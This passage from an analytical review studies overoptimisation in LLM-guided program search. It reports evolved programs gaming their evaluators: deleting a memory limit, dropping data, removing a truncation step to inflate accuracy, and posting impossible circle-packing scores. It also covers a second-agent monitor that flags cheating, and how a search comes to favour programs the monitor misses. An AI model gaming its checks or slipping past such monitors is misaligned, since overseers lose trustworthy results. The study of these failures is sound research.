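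MADE starts its search afresh on every task and considers at most 13 candidates per search, so the optimisation pressure is light. The table shows the results on its four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Measure | Before | After | Who scored the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (building AI software) | Requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% | Not stated |
| InfoBench, hard set (instructions with many constraints) | Answers meeting every constraint | 72% | 95% | Not stated |
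| BigGen (reasoning, planning and other abilities) | Average score out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | The judge agent |
| MatPlotBench (drawing charts) | Average score out of 100 | 46.20 | 59.85 | The judge agent |

"Before" means the best of the first four candidates for DevAI, and a single answer from a model without search for the others. No people rated the results, and Zhao and colleagues report no scores for the rounds in between.

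DevAI's second measure, the share of tasks solved outright, fell from 3.64% to 1.82% even as the share of requirements met rose. These percentages match two tasks and one task out of 55, so the fall is far too small to count as overoptimisation. It is also odd, because MADE keeps its best candidate and stops once every requirement is met. A task solved at the start should therefore stay solved if the same verdicts decided the final result. The drop could come from a different scorer, a fresh and inconsistent verdict from the same judge, or a comparison between separate runs.

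Zhao and colleagues also tried MADE on MatPlotBench with the judge's scores but without its comments, and the result fell from 59.85 to 54.30. As with the revised papers, the judge's own score can't show whether its comments improved the work or only revealed what this judge scores highly.

The paper warns that evolution could produce solutions that merely suit a judge's biases. But its only test of the judge was whether it scored the same charts consistently, and a biased judge can do that too.

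Unlike MADE, JET, the search over shopping agents, has an independent measure. That measure rose, which shows that an LLM judge can guide a program search to a real improvement. But JET's result, like MADE's, is a before-and-after comparison, so neither search provides a Goodhart curve or rules one out.

### Missing rules in executable evaluators

Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Cheng and colleagues searched for a program that spreads the experts across processors so that none is overloaded. One candidate achieved a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which meant ignoring most of the load. The researchers then required every expert to have at least one copy.

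Their other tasks produced similar failures. One program cut the cost of a data transfer by 90% by leaving out some of the data, and another got around a memory limit by deleting the limit.

The memory-saving programs exploited a similar gap. Poudel and colleagues ran four searches and tested the resulting programs with a requirement to delete 88% of the stored entries. Two of the programs kept every entry and scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 of a model that deletes nothing. An edit had removed the step that cuts the ranked list of tokens to the permitted length, and the evaluator measured accuracy without checking the length. With that step restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

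A longer search failed in the same way. At iteration 1,073, its best program scored 90.7 and stayed within the limit. By iteration 1,264, a program that kept everything had the top score, 95.6, and the search had discarded the earlier program.

Cheng and colleagues saw more of these exploits when the model could rewrite a whole file, so they recommend restricting it to small edits within a marked region. That helps only if the software enforces the markers. In the long search, the missing step was outside the editable region, but OpenEvolve applied the edit that removed it.

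A missing rule is relatively easy to fix once someone notices it. Poudel and colleagues now treat a list of the wrong length as invalid, even if the model is accurate with it. A judge's preference for a certain style is harder to fix, because that style may be acceptable in a good program.

### Jumps and smooth curves

In the long search, one edit turned a program that kept 17% of the entries into one that kept them all. There were no intermediate versions, so the proxy score jumped in the same step that made the program useless. In the reward-model experiments, by contrast, each point on the curve averages over many prompts and samples, some of which go wrong earlier than others.

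Averaging over many runs would turn the jumps into a smooth curve too. In an invented example, an honest run starts with a score of 50 and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in candidates, with proxy and gold always equal. Each new candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit with a proxy score of 95 and a gold score of 20, and the first exploit leads for the rest of the run. If $h(n)$ is the score of an honest run after $n$ candidates, the average gold score is

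$$0.999^n\,h(n)+20\,(1-0.999^n).$$

| Candidates | Runs that have jumped | Average proxy | Average gold | Gold in honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 60.3 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 72.4 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 300 | 25.9% | 80.0 | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 89.5 | 42.1 | 80.0 |

The average gold score peaks near 90 candidates and then falls, although no individual run declines gradually. Someone who can't detect the exploit should stop at about 90, but if they can detect it, they should block it and keep searching, because the runs that haven't found it are still improving. The average alone doesn't show this improvement, so a study should also plot its individual runs and report how many have jumped to the exploit.

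An average over only a few runs can hide a jump. If one of three runs goes from 90.7 to 95.6 and the other two stay at 90.7, the average rises by 1.6 points, which looks like ordinary progress. Cheng and colleagues used three runs for each of their comparisons. Long searches are also hard to repeat. Poudel and colleagues started three searches that each needed about seven days on one graphics processor, and only one finished.

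An LLM judge could plausibly produce either shape. The preamble in Wahi's contract-review prompts looks like a jump. But a judge biased toward detailed comments or elaborate error handling could reward a little more of them in every round, and gold might then decline gradually even within a single run.

### A second agent that looks for cheating

One response is to add another check inside the loop. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) describe Vesper, in which a coding agent improves programs that pack 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of the radii. Whenever a program passes the evaluator, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents.

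The table compares searches with and without this check, each with a budget of 40 million tokens. Program counts and flagged shares are averages of two runs, and scores are the best from either run.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs tried | Share flagged | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
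| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the check improved the search with the stronger model, but their figures don't support this. The best valid score was the same with and without the check, which used tokens that would have been enough to generate about a third more programs. In another version, the agents could consult a database of past attempts. There, the second agent flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs, and the best valid score was slightly lower with the check (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). With two runs per setting, these small differences are weak evidence of any effect.

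They also conclude that more capable models cheat more. The weaker model's highest scores are consistent with this, since they were plausible even without the check, but the comparison covers only two models. The flagged shares also do not measure the true rate of cheating, because the second agent, which always ran on the weaker model, may have missed some cases and flagged some honest programs.

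The check changed which program ranked first. Without it, the top program in the stronger model's search was worthless, and the researchers recovered a valid result afterwards by discarding every score above 3. That cut-off was easy to choose because the best known packings score about 2.636. A judge's rating of an essay or a piece of software has no equivalent cut-off.

A gold curve therefore depends on which program the experimenter scores at each budget. If it's the program the search would return, the curve drops sharply when an exploit first ranks highest. If it's the best valid program found so far, the curve can never fall. Poudel and colleagues made the second choice when they reported the program from iteration 1,073 and set aside a later one that ranked higher. That is reasonable when the goal is a good program, but it would hide overoptimisation in an experiment meant to measure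 it.

The second agent is also an LLM judge, and the search now selects for programs that the agent fails to flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs cheat and the agent catches 90 of them. The remaining ten may well have the highest scores in the store, in which case the search returns one of them. The agent's 90% catch rate is therefore very little evidence about whether the winner cheats, and its approval of the winner can't serve as a gold score.

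### Proxy evaluators corrected by real results

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *Janus* for problems where a proper test of each program is slow. They illustrate the danger of a fixed proxy with a search for fluorescent proteins. As the search moved away from the proxy's training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Proxy and gold diverged here, but the proxy was a learned predictor rather than an LLM judge, and the search changed proteins rather than programs.

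Janus evolves its proxies along with the programs. A language model writes these proxies as small evaluator programs containing plausible formulas for the problem, and Janus fits their parameters to the real results collected so far. Janus then uses the proxies to rank new candidates and mostly tests the highest-ranked ones. A program enters the population only after a real test gives a valid result, and Janus uses each result to refit the proxies. A proxy's error can therefore waste a test or delay testing a good program, but it can't by itself put a bad program into the population.

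Across five design tasks with three runs each, Janus needed 59.1% fewer real tests on average to reach 99% of the improvement achieved by a search without proxies. The reduction ranged from 16.7% to 82.8%. However, Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real test.

The evolved evaluators also ranked programs better than the original ones. Liu and colleagues refitted an original and an evolved evaluator on the same data, then had each rank 40 later programs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top three, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for battery charging, from 0.00 to 0.69 for network control and from 0.61 to 0.92 for an optical component. Without evaluator evolution, the final improvement fell from 656% to 430% on the optical task and from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task.

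One of the methods compared with Janus is close to an LLM judge. A language model read each new program, together with up to 50 earlier programs and their real results, and predicted its quality. Averaged over the budget, this method guided the search less well than Janus on all five tasks. The plots follow real scores as the number of tests grows, but they aren't the missing gold curve for program search, because they show the best real result so far, which can't fall, and because no program could survive on the model's prediction alone.

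The "real" scores in Janus aren't an independent measure of the search either, because they decide which programs survive and which one wins. They come from a detailed simulation. The network task, for example, averages six simulated runs that use two fixed random seeds, so the search can favour programs that happen to suit those seeds. If the simulator leaves out something that matters in an actual network, the search can exploit that too, and the winner's score will still rise.

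Any gold score that influences selection becomes part of the proxy, so measuring the result requires scores the search has never used. For network control, that would mean at least new seeds and traffic patterns, and ideally a test on a physical network.
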